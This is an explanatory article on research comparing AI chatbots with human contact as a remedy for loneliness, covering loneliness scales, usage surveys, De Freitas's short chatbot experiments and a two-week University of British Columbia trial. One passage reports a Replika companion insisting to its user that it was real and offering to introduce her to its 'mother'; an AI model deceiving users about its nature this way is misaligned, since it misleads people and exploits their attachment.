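# Chatbots compared with people as a remedy for loneliness

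## What was reported in September 2026, and how loneliness is measured

Loneliness is the distress of having less social connection than one wants. Since AI chatbots became able to converse fluently, some people have turned to them for company, and researchers have studied whether this helps. Press coverage in September 2026 reported that chatbots still do not match human contact for connection and well-being.

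That is a broad claim, and much of the research in the news that month addressed something narrower. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 6 September 2026) described research in the journal *Psychology & Marketing*, which reported that companions that imitate emotional intelligence can improve users' mental health while possibly damaging their relationships with people. Both effects were stronger when users met the chatbot through augmented reality, which lays computer graphics over a view of the real world, than when they only exchanged text. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a 12-month follow-up of Character.AI users posted the same month, also concerns how a chatbot affects the rest of someone's social life. Whether a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as a person would is a separate question, and answering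 it requires a direct comparison. Researchers at the University of British Columbia made one in a two-week experiment with first-year students, which the university wrote up as *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

Whether the September claim is right depends a good deal on how researchers measure loneliness and what they compare the chatbot with.

### Being lonely and being alone

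Social isolation means having few social contacts. An outsider can measure it by counting the people someone meets in a week or the meals they eat alone. Loneliness is a feeling, and only the person who has it can report it. A student in a crowded residence hall may be very lonely, while a retired man who sees only his daughter, on Sundays, may be isolated but content.

Researchers use different questionnaires to measure loneliness and social contact. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* measures social contact with the LSNS-6, the six-question version of the Lubben Social Network Scale, which covers contact with family and friends and the support available from them. One typical question asks how many relatives a person sees or hears from at least once a month. The paper treats loneliness as a mismatch between the relationships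 people want and the ones they have. A larger network tends to narrow that gap, but how much any one relationship helps depends on its quality and the need it meets. Other measures of social contact have the same limit. Pfeiffer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), found that people speak 30% fewer words than they did two decades ago, but a word count doesn't measure how they feel about speaking less.

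The distinction matters for health. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined 70 studies. Social isolation, loneliness and living alone each independently predicted a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death. This doesn't prove that they cause early death, since illness can also cut people off from others. Still, a chatbot that made an isolated man feel better but left him just as isolated would address only part of his problem.

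A device can change both how alone people are and how lonely they feel, which makes it hard to tell what caused any improvement. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a study by Valerie Jones of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, who gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. They were to use the device for at least half an hour a day, for greetings, jokes, games, meditations and video calls. One participant, Richard, used it to call his niece, whom he had not seen for a long time. Bennett remarks that at that moment he was neither alone nor lonely. Over three months the participants' loneliness fell slightly, and it fell more among those whose Echo had a screen. Some of the decline may be due to the jokes and greetings, and some is presumably due to contact with other people, such as Richard's call to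 his niece.

A person who rates their loneliness a few minutes after a pleasant chat is reporting how they feel just then, and a real drop can disappear within hours. Julian De Freitas, who led the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), makes a similarly limited claim in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that "even brief, synthetic interactions can provide emotional relief". Li, one of the researchers on the British Columbia experiment, told 404 Media that AI can ease negative feelings but cannot replace humans in building connections. The two statements are compatible. To find out whether relief leads to a lasting change, researchers have to ask again days or weeks later, and ideally once more after the experiment ends. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), in which they had ChatGPT users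 give up AI assistants for two weeks. They measured loneliness at the end of the break and again two weeks after people had returned to their usual habits.

### Turning a feeling into a number

The standard instrument is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which takes its name from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its full version has 20 questions. Large surveys often use a three-question version:

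- How often do you feel that you lack companionship?
- How often do you feel left out?
- How often do you feel isolated from others?

"Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" scores 2 and "often" scores 3, so the total runs from 3 (least lonely) to 9 (most lonely).

An imaginary student in her first month at university lacks companionship some of the time (2), often feels left out (3) and hardly ever feels isolated (1), so her score is 6. Two weeks later she has found some people to eat lunch with and feels left out only some of the time (2). Her other two answers are unchanged, so her score is 5.

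A single-item measure would consist of one direct question, such as "How often do you feel lonely?", with the same three possible answers. She might well choose "some of the time" on both occasions, because her improvement was too small to move her from one answer to the next. Her UCLA score would then show an improvement that the single question missed, even though she answered honestly throughout. The wording also matters, because some people dislike calling themselves lonely and the three UCLA questions never use the word. A single question about feeling isolated would show no improvement for our student, because she never felt isolated in the first place.

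The other weakness of a single question is noise. People's answers wobble with their mood, with the weather, with how they happen to read the question that day. When a researcher adds up several answers, part of the wobble cancels out. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the size of the gain. Let *r* be the reliability of one question, meaning the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. The reliability of *k* similar questions together is then

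*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If one question has a reliability of 0.5, three reach 0.75 and twenty reach about 0.95.

Noise in the outcome also makes an effect look smaller than it is, because the measured effect in standard deviations equals the true one times the square root of the reliability. A true effect of 0.15, which is about the size often seen in this field, would show up as about 0.11 on the single question and 0.13 on the three-question scale. A study using the single question would need about 50% more participants than one using the three-question scale to have the same chance of detecting the effect. So when a study finds a change on the UCLA scale but none on a one-question measure, the results do not necessarily conflict, because a null result on one question is weak evidence that nothing changed.

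### Companions, assistants and how many people use them

An AI companion, such as Replika, is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI is a platform that offers many of them as invented personas. Zhang and colleagues mention fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and therapists, along with personas that users create. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot that people use mostly for practical tasks.

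Companion chatbots and general-purpose ones overlap. The American Psychological Association's definition of companions, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) quotes, covers AI "specifically designed to simulate human companionship", which would exclude ChatGPT. Yet the same article lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that provide companions, and reports that more than 23,000 people signed a petition asking OpenAI not to retire GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 3,200 new companion apps in 2025, more than double the number for 2024.

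People mostly use assistants for things other than company. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, looking for information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection came up in only 1.9% of messages, though the share of people who ever bring them up could be a good deal larger. In their own trial, 84.4% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use.

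Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In its chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 4% of adults, or roughly ten million Americans, said they ever use chatbots for companicnship. In the same chart, 10% said they use them for emotional support or advice, and 42% to search for information. Adults under 30 are the most likely to get emotional support from a chatbot, and one in five does so, according to Pew's figures by age (2026).

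Researchers at Elon University in North Carolina reached a far higher estimate, 27% of US adults who use the internet, according to the Social Science Research Council's notice of *The Rise of AI Companions*. The difference comes largely from the definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) counts seven kinds of use. The first is amusing or entertaining oneself, and the others include companionship when lonely, romantic chat, advice on personal matters and roleplay. In Pew's survey, 25% of adults said they use chatbots for fun or entertainment. That is close to Elon's total, which suggests that counting entertainment explains much of the gap. Pew's 4% is the better guide to how many people go to a chatbot for company, and the 10% who want emotional support is a looser upper figure.

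The Elon survey is more useful for what those users think of their chatbots. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users in May 2026 to find a representative 1,000 who use AI socially or emotionally. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was "more complicated". Newsday reports a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true share who consider their chatbot a friend is probably between 27% and 35%.

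In a Pew survey from June 2026, 39% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). These figures measure public opinion, not the actual effects of chatbots.

### Compared with what?

If a survey finds that people who use companion chatbots are lonelier than people who do not, the chatbots may have made them lonely, but it is at least as likely that lonely people sought out the chatbots. Surveying the same people again a year later helps somewhat, because researchers can see which came first, but something else, such as a divorce or an illness, could still have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

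Random assignment deals with this. The researcher in effect tosses a coin to decide which group each participant joins. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, age, shyness, and everything nobody thought to measure. If they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the difference in treatment is the likely cause. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day.

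The one-day group is the control group, used to estimate what would have happened anyway. It is needed because people often join a loneliness study at a low point, and low points tend to pass. Filling in questionnaires and hearing from a friendly research team may also help. Fortune describes a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That result is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how similar people who didn't use the chatbot fared over the same months.

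Researchers usually report the result as a standardized coefficient, β, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. In a survey, a β of 0.1 between chatbot use and loneliness means that people whose use is one standard deviation above average are, on average, 0.1 standard deviations lonelier than average. In a trial, β commonly gives the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues report β = −0.10 for loneliness after the two-week break, with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that if the break had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance in about 3 trials out of 100.

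A β of 0.1 is small. If scores on the three-question UCLA scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap of a tenth of that is 0.2 points, equivalent to one participant in five lowering one answer by one step. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the less lonely group would be the less lonely of the two about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. An effect this size could matter across millions of users, but hardly any of them would notice it.

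That leaves the choice of what the control group does, and much of the apparent disagreement about chatbots and loneliness starts here. The researcher can compare a chatbot with nothing, with another pastime or with a person. Here is an invented trial that does all three, with average scores on the 3-to-9 scale:

| What the group did | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
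| Kept a diary | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Talked to a chatbot | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Talked to a person | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

A team that ran only the first and third groups would report that chatbots reduce loneliness. If the control group kept a diary, the team would probably conclude that a chatbot is barely better than a diary. If the control group talked to people, the team would conclude that chatbots help less than people do. In all three cases, the same chatbot users improve by the same half a point.

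Each comparison answers a different question. Comparing a chatbot with nothing shows whether it helps someone who has nobody to call at two in the morning. Comparing it with another pastime shows whether the conversation matters or any absorbing activity would do. The September claim needs the third comparison, with a human partner, so a trial without one can neither support nor refute it, however well its chatbot did.

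Results differ even among studies that include a human partner. In experiments led by De Freitas, the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports, talking to an AI companion was comparable to talking with a person and better than YouTube, video games and social media, which did little for loneliness. In the British Columbia study, the human partner worked better than the chatbot. Both teams compared a chatbot with a person, so the choice of comparison cannot explain the difference. Duration is a more likely explanation, because De Freitas was writing about brief interactions, while the students in British Columbia texted for two weeks.

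## Single-session experiments: relief right after a chat

The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from a series of studies by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Ahmet and Zeliha Uğuralp of Bilkent University in Turkey, and Stefano Puntoni of the Wharton School. They released six studies in 2024 as a working paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, and published a revised set of five in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. De Freitas got the idea while working on a business-school case about Replika in 2022, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The company's investors told him that the app made its users less lonely, so he built his own chatbot to investigate.

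### What lonely users write

The working paper starts with people who already talk to chatbots. The team studied 3,201 conversations on Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and found that users openly expressed loneliness in 4.9% of them. The share of conversations involving lonely users is probably higher, since many lonely people never say so. Conversations that mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the others.

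The team then collected about 47,000 App Store reviews of ChatGPT and five companion apps, and trained a language model to pick out the ones that mentioned loneliness. These made up 19.5% of the reviews for Replika and 0.4% of those for ChatGPT. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave Replika 4.7 stars on average, and the rest gave it 4.0. Among the five companion apps, those whose reviewers mentioned loneliness more often had higher average ratings.

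In an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, De Freitas concluded from this that people who used the apps to reduce loneliness got more out of them. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on only five apps, which differ in many ways besides how many lonely people use them. Someone whose companion app left them lonelier may also have deleted it without writing a review. In the working paper, the team more cautiously noted that lonely users might simply give higher ratings.

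### A chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

To find out whether chatbots cause the improvement, the team ran an experiment in April 2023. They recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned each to one of five fifteen-minute activities. Some chatted with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with a chatbot presented as a person. Others watched YouTube, and the rest sat alone with their thoughts, without devices or pets. Everyone answered the three UCLA questions on a 100-point scale just before and just after the activity.

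The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that is now several generations old. Its instructions described it as creative, interesting and able to "talk nonstop for hours". The program gave it the last 40 messages so that it could stay consistent with details it had already mentioned, such as having a dog. Longer replies took longer to arrive, as they would from someone typing.

| Fifteen minutes of | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
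|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points, or around a quarter of a standard deviation, whether people talked to another participant or knowingly to a chatbot. On the 3-to-9 scoring of the UCLA questions, that would be about 0.4 points, as if two in five participants had lowered one answer by one step. De Freitas's newspaper article reports drops of 19 "percentage points" for a person and 20 for an AI companion, but these match the changes as percentages of the starting score. A fall from 38.4 to 31.3 is 7 points, or 19%.

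So did the chatbot match a human? The two averages are certainly close, but the groups were small, and the working paper tests each group's change separately without comparing the two changes. Its published statistics allow a rough comparison. Dividing each change by its *t*-value gives its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it. This comes to 7.1 / 2.48 ≈ 2.9 points for the people with a human partner and 6.8 / 3.85 ≈ 1.8 for those with the chatbot. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

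√(2.9² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.4 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the person's. The data are compatible with equal effects, but also with a person being twice as effective as the chatbot.

The chatbot's lead over YouTube is uncertain for the same reason. It is 3.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it could easily be due to chance. The lead over doing nothing is much more certain, at nearly 12 points, though about 5 of those points come from the idle group getting lonelier during a fairly unpleasant fifteen minutes without a phone.

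The team also dropped 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a question that checked whether they had understood the questionnaire. The question was confusing. All the results remained significant and pointed the same way when the researchers put those people back in, which eases the concern about losing half the sample.

I would worry more about the human partners.

The human partners were other Mechanical Turk workers who happened to arrive within a minute and were taking part for three dollars. The chatbot, Jessie, had instructions to be interesting and talkative, but nobody had picked the human partners for those qualities. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot designed for conversation with a random stranger, in 15-minute text chats. A friend might have relieved loneliness much more than a stranger did.

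The results for the disguised chatbot are harder to interpret. Only 37% of the people in that group believed they were talking to a person, and the team analysed only those 32. Their loneliness fell the most, by 9.9 points. Believing they had a human partner may have helped, or people who were enjoying the conversation may have been more inclined to believe their partner was human. Experiments that randomly label the same reply as human or AI avoid this ambiguity.

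### A week of daily chats

In April 2024 the team repeated the test over seven days. One group talked to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day, while a control group only rated their loneliness once a day. By then Jessie ran on GPT-4 and could keep track of earlier conversations. After every ten messages from a user, GPT-4 summarised the information it had gathered about them. The researchers also rewrote the instructions to make Jessie caring but not overly enthusiastic. If a user went quiet for two minutes, Jessie sent a message to check in.

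Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. It fell on all seven days, most sharply on the first. After their chats, they were also about 5 points less lonely than the 362 people in the control group, and the gap was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

People who didn't like Jessie may have dropped out, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. In the chatbot group, 23% left before the end, compared with 14% of the control group. The team got similar results when they matched people from the two groups on demographics and, separately, when they included the dropouts. More people may have left the chatbot group simply because its daily sessions took about 20 minutes, compared with under two minutes for the control group.

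Participants in the 2023 experiment also predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel after their fifteen minutes. Those about to talk to a chatbot underestimated the benefit, expecting a score of 43.6 and ending up at 34.5. Those about to talk to a person were roughly right. In the week-long study, 246 other people only imagined the daily chats and predicted an average drop of 4.4 points, when the real one was 5.9. This error was much smaller and was not significant on any single day. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had raised people's expectations in the meantime, which seems plausible.

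### Feeling heard

De Freitas and his colleagues favour the explanation that a companion makes people feel heard. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) break this experience into five parts: having a voice, attention, empathy, respect and some common ground with the listener. A chatbot may not feel empathy, but its user can still feel they have received it.

In May 2024 the team randomly assigned 1,381 people to fifteen minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first was Jessie, and the second was a general assistant instructed to be formal, concise and impersonal. The third declined every request except basic arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Afterwards people rated how heard they felt, using three statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". They also rated the chatbot's performance, for example whether it kept track of the conversation.

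| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| Plain assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited chatbot | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant. Since all three chatbots used the same model, the difference must come from how the researchers set them up.

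To see how much of it feeling heard could explain, the team used a mediation analysis, which multiplies two quantities. One is how much more heard people felt with the companion than with the assistant, which was 45.8 points. The other is how much further loneliness fell for each extra point of feeling heard, among people who had the same chatbot and rated its performance equally. The published results imply a value of about 0.133. The product is

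45.8 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1 points,

or nearly all of the companion's advantage. Performance accounted for much less, between 1.2 and 2.7 points depending on the comparison.

The 0.133 figure is the weakest part of the evidence because the experiment randomized which chatbot people got, not how heard they felt. People rated Jessie and their own loneliness in the same sitting, so someone who left the chat in a better mood for any other reason might have rated Jessie as more understanding and themselves as less lonely. The experiment shows that a caring companion relieves loneliness more than a cold assistant does, and feeling heard is a reasonable but unproven explanation.

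The assistant was also colder than most commercial ones. Its users saw "Processing your request, please wait" while they waited, whereas Jessie's users saw "Jessie is writing…". Each of the assistant's messages also carried a label saying an AI system had generated it. An ordinary assistant that responds kindly to an account of a bad day would probably fall somewhere between the two.

The journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that neither self-disclosure nor distraction alone explains the drop in loneliness after a chat. According to an account of a seminar that De Freitas gave in 2025, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the chatbot reduced loneliness more than writing a journal, which lets people put their troubles into words without a listener, and more than YouTube, which offers distraction.

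In a separate experiment, reported in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people said they felt happier after discussing a topic with a chatbot than after journaling about it, and the difference was larger for more negative topics. But mood can improve without loneliness falling. The students in the UBC experiment also felt less negative after chatting with a bot than after journaling, yet were no less lonely two weeks later.

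### Could participants guess the purpose?

People in experiments often work out what the researchers hope to find and, without meaning to mislead, answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This was a risk here because participants rated their loneliness, talked to a friendly chatbot for fifteen minutes, and then rated their loneliness again. In the week-long study and the comparison of three chatbots, the researchers even asked participants what the questions had been about, and excluded anyone who didn't choose "loneliness" over "joint pain" and "nutritional advice".

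The team responded with one more experiment, in which 713 people talked to either Jessie or the limited chatbot and rated their loneliness only afterwards. Jessie's users averaged 25.6 and the others 36.9, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Asking about loneliness beforehand therefore cannot have produced the effect. The difference also doesn't seem to come from the limited chatbot making its users lonelier, because their average was almost the same as the scores people gave before chatting in the previous experiment.

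This removes one clue to the study's purpose. But someone who is asked three questions about loneliness after fifteen minutes with an attentive companion can still guess the expected answer, which is probably not true of someone who has been converting miles into kilometres.

However, people in the 2023 experiment felt less lonely after talking to the chatbot than they had predicted, so they were not just confirming their own expectations. Demand effects may well have inflated the results, but they seem unlikely to explain an 11-point gap alone.

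### From minutes to weeks

In all of these experiments, people rated their loneliness right after the chat. Li, of the British Columbia study, accepts that people feel better at that point, but told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard" and compared it to eating candy. De Freitas and his colleagues have become more cautious. They concluded in the working paper that companions can reduce loneliness over a day and a week, but the journal article, as quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, refers to "momentary feelings of loneliness".

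In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, most of the relief wore off between sessions. If every chat had permanently lowered loneliness by 5.9 points, seven chats would have lowered it by about 41, more than the average starting score. Over the week, the chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their chats. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the three days for which the paper gives that group's scores in the text. People who had talked to Jessie the day before thus seem to have been about as lonely as people who had never talked to Jessie.

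Loneliness fell during the week in both groups, by 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 without it, so the chatbot doesn't explain the decline. The researchers suspect that people found the daily questions themselves caring. De Freitas's article in To Vima describes a 16-point reduction "over the course of the week", but that figure matches the average drop within a single session, which was 5.9 points, or about 16% of the starting score.

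Temporary relief still has value, since a person who feels lonely most evenings might be glad of an hour's respite each time. The drops in loneliness were similar in size from the second day to the seventh, so the effect didn't wear out within a week. According to the seminar account, lonelier people benefited more, but low points tend to pass anyway, so the fair comparison is with equally lonely people who had no chatbot.

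The effect over months depends on what people do with the relief. Loneliness is unpleasant partly because it pushes people to look for company. A man who feels better after talking to a chatbot may find the energy to ring a friend, or he may no longer feel the need to. His loneliness score fifteen minutes into the chat would be the same in both cases.

A single session also leaves out much of what another person can offer. Two strangers on Mechanical Turk talk for 15 minutes and never meet again, so neither can remember the other's exam next week or suggest getting lunch. If the benefits of human contact build up over repeated conversations, an experiment this short would miss them, and a chatbot could help as much as a person in one session but less over the following weeks.

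## Two weeks of texting: a chatbot against a fellow student

The University of British Columbia researchers expected a chatbot to help about as much as a person would. In De Freitas's fifteen-minute experiment, the two had relieved loneliness by similar amounts, and the team wanted to know whether this relief adds up when people chat every day. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk, Abhay Singh, Lyle Ungar and Elizabeth Dunn followed 296 first-semester students for two weeks and published the results in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* as *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. They preregistered the study, putting their plan on record in advance, which left them less room to pick whichever result looked best.

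Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that the study used first-year students because many of them are at risk of loneliness, having left their friends and family behind almost overnight. According to Forbes' *The Truth About Those Misleading Headlines Proclaiming That Humans Outdo AI*, the students signed up for what the researchers described as a study of student experiences, in return for course credit or $20. They were around 18 years old, and 72% were women.

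### How Sam worked

The chatbot, Sam, ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was already dated when the study came out. Its instructions, which drew on research into what makes a good friend, were to acknowledge people's feelings, ask follow-up questions and encourage people to enjoy their good news, which psychologists call capitalization. Li described the result to Hepburn as a "perfect roommate", always listening and never judging. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave Sam a memory, so that Sam and a student could return to a subject, such as a barbecue, three days later. Sam also used emojis and tried to write like a first-year student.

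*The human advantage we're not leveraging*, by Freeland Fisher, quotes an instruction telling the chatbot, Sam, that it was "not a human peer" but a "friendly, positive, and supportive AI friend". The researchers also told it not to press students for personal disclosures. Commercial companions can be less restrained. Freeland Fisher's own Replika "boyfriend" occasionally insisted that it was real and offered to introduce her to its mother. The experiment therefore tested a fairly honest, well-behaved companion. An app designed to deepen its users' attachment could have better or worse effects.

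### Fourteen days on Discord

The researchers randomly assigned each student to text with Sam, text with another first-year student or keep a journal. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students with a human partner first met that partner briefly in the laboratory. Everyone then used private rooms on Discord, a messaging app popular with students. The journal group wrote one sentence about each day. The other two groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day, and a simple "hello" did not count. At 9 p.m. the researchers texted a reminder to anyone who had not yet done their task.

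Most students texted far more than the minimum. Petrova reported that both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day, while Li told Hepburn the figure was above ten. Students wrote about as much to Sam as to a person, so a lack of use can't explain Sam's results.

The team later analysed about 2,000 daily conversations, which gives a rough idea of how many students kept going. With three groups of equal size, 99 students could have had 99 × 14 ≈ 1,390 conversations with Sam, and 49 pairs of students could have had 49 × 14 ≈ 690 with each other, or about 2,080 in total. If the researchers counted each pair's daily exchange as one conversation, students missed few days, and drop-out was probably too low to distort the results much.

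Students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on Day 15, and answered a short survey on each of the 14 days in between. Unlike in De Freitas's experiments, any brief benefit from a conversation had time to fade before the final measurement.

### From percentages to points

Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted with a person and by around 2% among those who texted with the chatbot Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It also fell by about 2% in the journal group.

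The size of these changes is easier to judge in points. After the two weeks, the paper's averages, as quoted by Forbes, were 1.85 for students with a human partner, 1.98 for those with Sam and 2.00 for the journal group. These fit the usual scoring of the full UCLA scale, in which each answer scores from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"), with 2 meaning "rarely", and a student's score is the average of their answers. The three-question version is scored differently.

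A score that has fallen by 9% is 91% of what it was, so the students with a human partner must have started at about

1.85 / 0.91 ≈ 2.03,

which means that they improved by 2.03 − 1.85 = 0.18 points. The same steps give the other two rows:

| What students did | Before (calculated) | After (published) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted with a fellow student | 2.03 | 1.85 | −0.18 |
| Texted with Sam | 2.02 | 1.98 | −0.04 |
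| Wrote one sentence a day | 2.04 | 2.00 | −0.04 |

The starting scores were almost identical, as they should be after random assignment. On a 20-question version, a fall of 0.18 points would mean the average student lowered three or four answers by one step, compared with less than one answer with Sam.

Points are safer to compare than percentages, which are a little misleading here because the lowest possible score is 1. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 3, the students with a human partner would have gone from 1.03 to 0.85, a fall of about 18%.

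### Testing the difference

According to many reports of the experiment, including UBC's own, loneliness fell significantly among the students who texted with a person but not among those who texted with Sam. These are two separate comparisons, each between one group's scores before and after the texting, rather than a direct comparison of the two groups.

Suppose a trial found that loneliness fell by 0.10 points with a human partner and by 0.08 with a chatbot, each with a standard error of 0.045. Researchers usually call a change significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The first change is 2.2 times its standard error and the second 1.8 times, so only the human partner "significantly reduced loneliness". But the two reductions differ by just 0.02 points, with a standard error of about 0.06. This hypothetical trial would have found practically no difference between a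 person and a chatbot, yet journalists could still report that only people help.

What the claim needs is a direct test of one group against the other. Li and her colleagues ran one, and it supports them. After two weeks, students with a human partner were significantly less lonely than those with Sam, and also significantly less lonely than those who kept a journal. The published standard errors, 0.03 for the human group and 0.04 for each of the others, show roughly how certain this is. The difference between a person and Sam is 1.98 − 1.85 = 0.13 points, with a standard error of

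√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.03 to 0.23 points in the person's favour. It may be somewhat wider, because this calculation treats all the students as independent, but two students who text each other and get on well may both become less lonely. The evidence that the human partner did better is still reasonably good, though the size of the advantage is uncertain.

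A standard error of 0.04 in a group of about 100 implies a standard deviation of around 0.4 points in individual scores. The human advantage would then be about a third of a standard deviation, or perhaps a quarter if the researchers adjusted the averages for how lonely students were at the start. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one with the human partner would be less lonely nearly 60% of the time. The effect is modest but good for two weeks of texting, and it is about three times as large as the effect Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants.

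The comparison between Sam and the journal is much less precise. Sam's users ended up 0.02 points less lonely than the journal writers, with a confidence interval from about 0.09 points in the journal's favour to 0.13 in Sam's. "No more effective than journaling" fairly summarises the best estimate, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit over journaling. It also had no group that did nothing, so the small drop in loneliness in both groups may have come from writing something every day or from the students settling in.

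### Isolation, mood and closeness

The daily surveys mostly followed the same pattern. Students who texted with a person felt less isolated and reported more positive emotions than the journal group, according to Barratt (2026), who covered the experiment for the British Psychological Society. Sam's users showed neither improvement. The isolation question was about a feeling, so it measured something closer to loneliness than to social isolation.

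However, both Sam and the human partners reduced negative mood compared with journaling. Li told Hepburn that the chatbot was "like a digital painkiller", which eases the symptom for a while without treating its cause.

More surprisingly, students felt as close to Sam as others did to their human partners. Lau reports in *AI Can Comfort You, But It Can’t Replace a Friend* that they also felt about as socially connected during the interactions, whichever group they were in. The groups differed when the researchers asked how lonely the students were in general. If they had asked only about the conversations, they would probably have concluded that a chatbot is as good as a person.

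That largely reconciles this experiment with De Freitas's. In his week-long study, most of the relief from a chat with Jessie had worn off by the next day. Sam's users likewise felt better in some ways during the two weeks but ended them no less lonely than the journal group. The British Columbia experiment also tested a human partner over the same period, and the benefit of texting one was still there on Day 15.

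Nobody measured loneliness again after that, so the benefit of texting a person may have faded too. The researchers left the Discord rooms open for another week, during which 3% of the journal group kept writing, 14% of the chatbot group kept chatting with Sam, and 33% of those with a human partner kept texting them. Freeland Fisher reports that 37% exchanged contact details with their partner.

Forbes takes the 33% as a sign that the human bonds were weak, since two thirds of the students didn't continue with someone they could have known for the rest of their degree. This is reasonable, but the figure covers only Discord. Some pairs moved to Instagram, and a pair who had started having lunch together might no longer have needed the chat room. It also seems rather successful to me that a third of randomly paired students stayed in touch, since few of the people we meet in a first week at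 university become friends.

### Rating the empathy in the messages

Sam may have done poorly because it was a bad listener. It was instructed to be empathetic, but chatbots don't always follow their instructions. To check, the researchers had a GPT model from the same family as Sam's rate how much empathy and engagement each side showed in the roughly 2,000 daily conversations.

Sam scored substantially higher than the human partners on both. However, the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards another student. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot* quotes the researchers as writing that this raises the possibility that people "may also need the opportunity to provide empathy".

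Barratt doubts the ratings, because nobody can see how the model arrived at them and it may have made things up. She also quotes the researchers on whether Sam showed empathy, "it is possible that in practice, it often failed to do so", and presents this as one explanation for the result. But Li told Hepburn that this worry prompted the analysis, which found the opposite. If the ratings are right, a lack of empathetic language doesn't explain the result.

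It is harder to say whether they are right. A GPT model may give higher scores to another GPT model's writing, and to phrases that sound caring than to ones that comfort people. Hepburn gives the example of a student who says she is homesick and gets the reply "yeah, me too". An automatic rater might give that reply a low score, although it could mean more to her than a carefully worded paragraph from Sam. Ratings by people, ideally the students who received the messages, could show whether the scores match what people felt.

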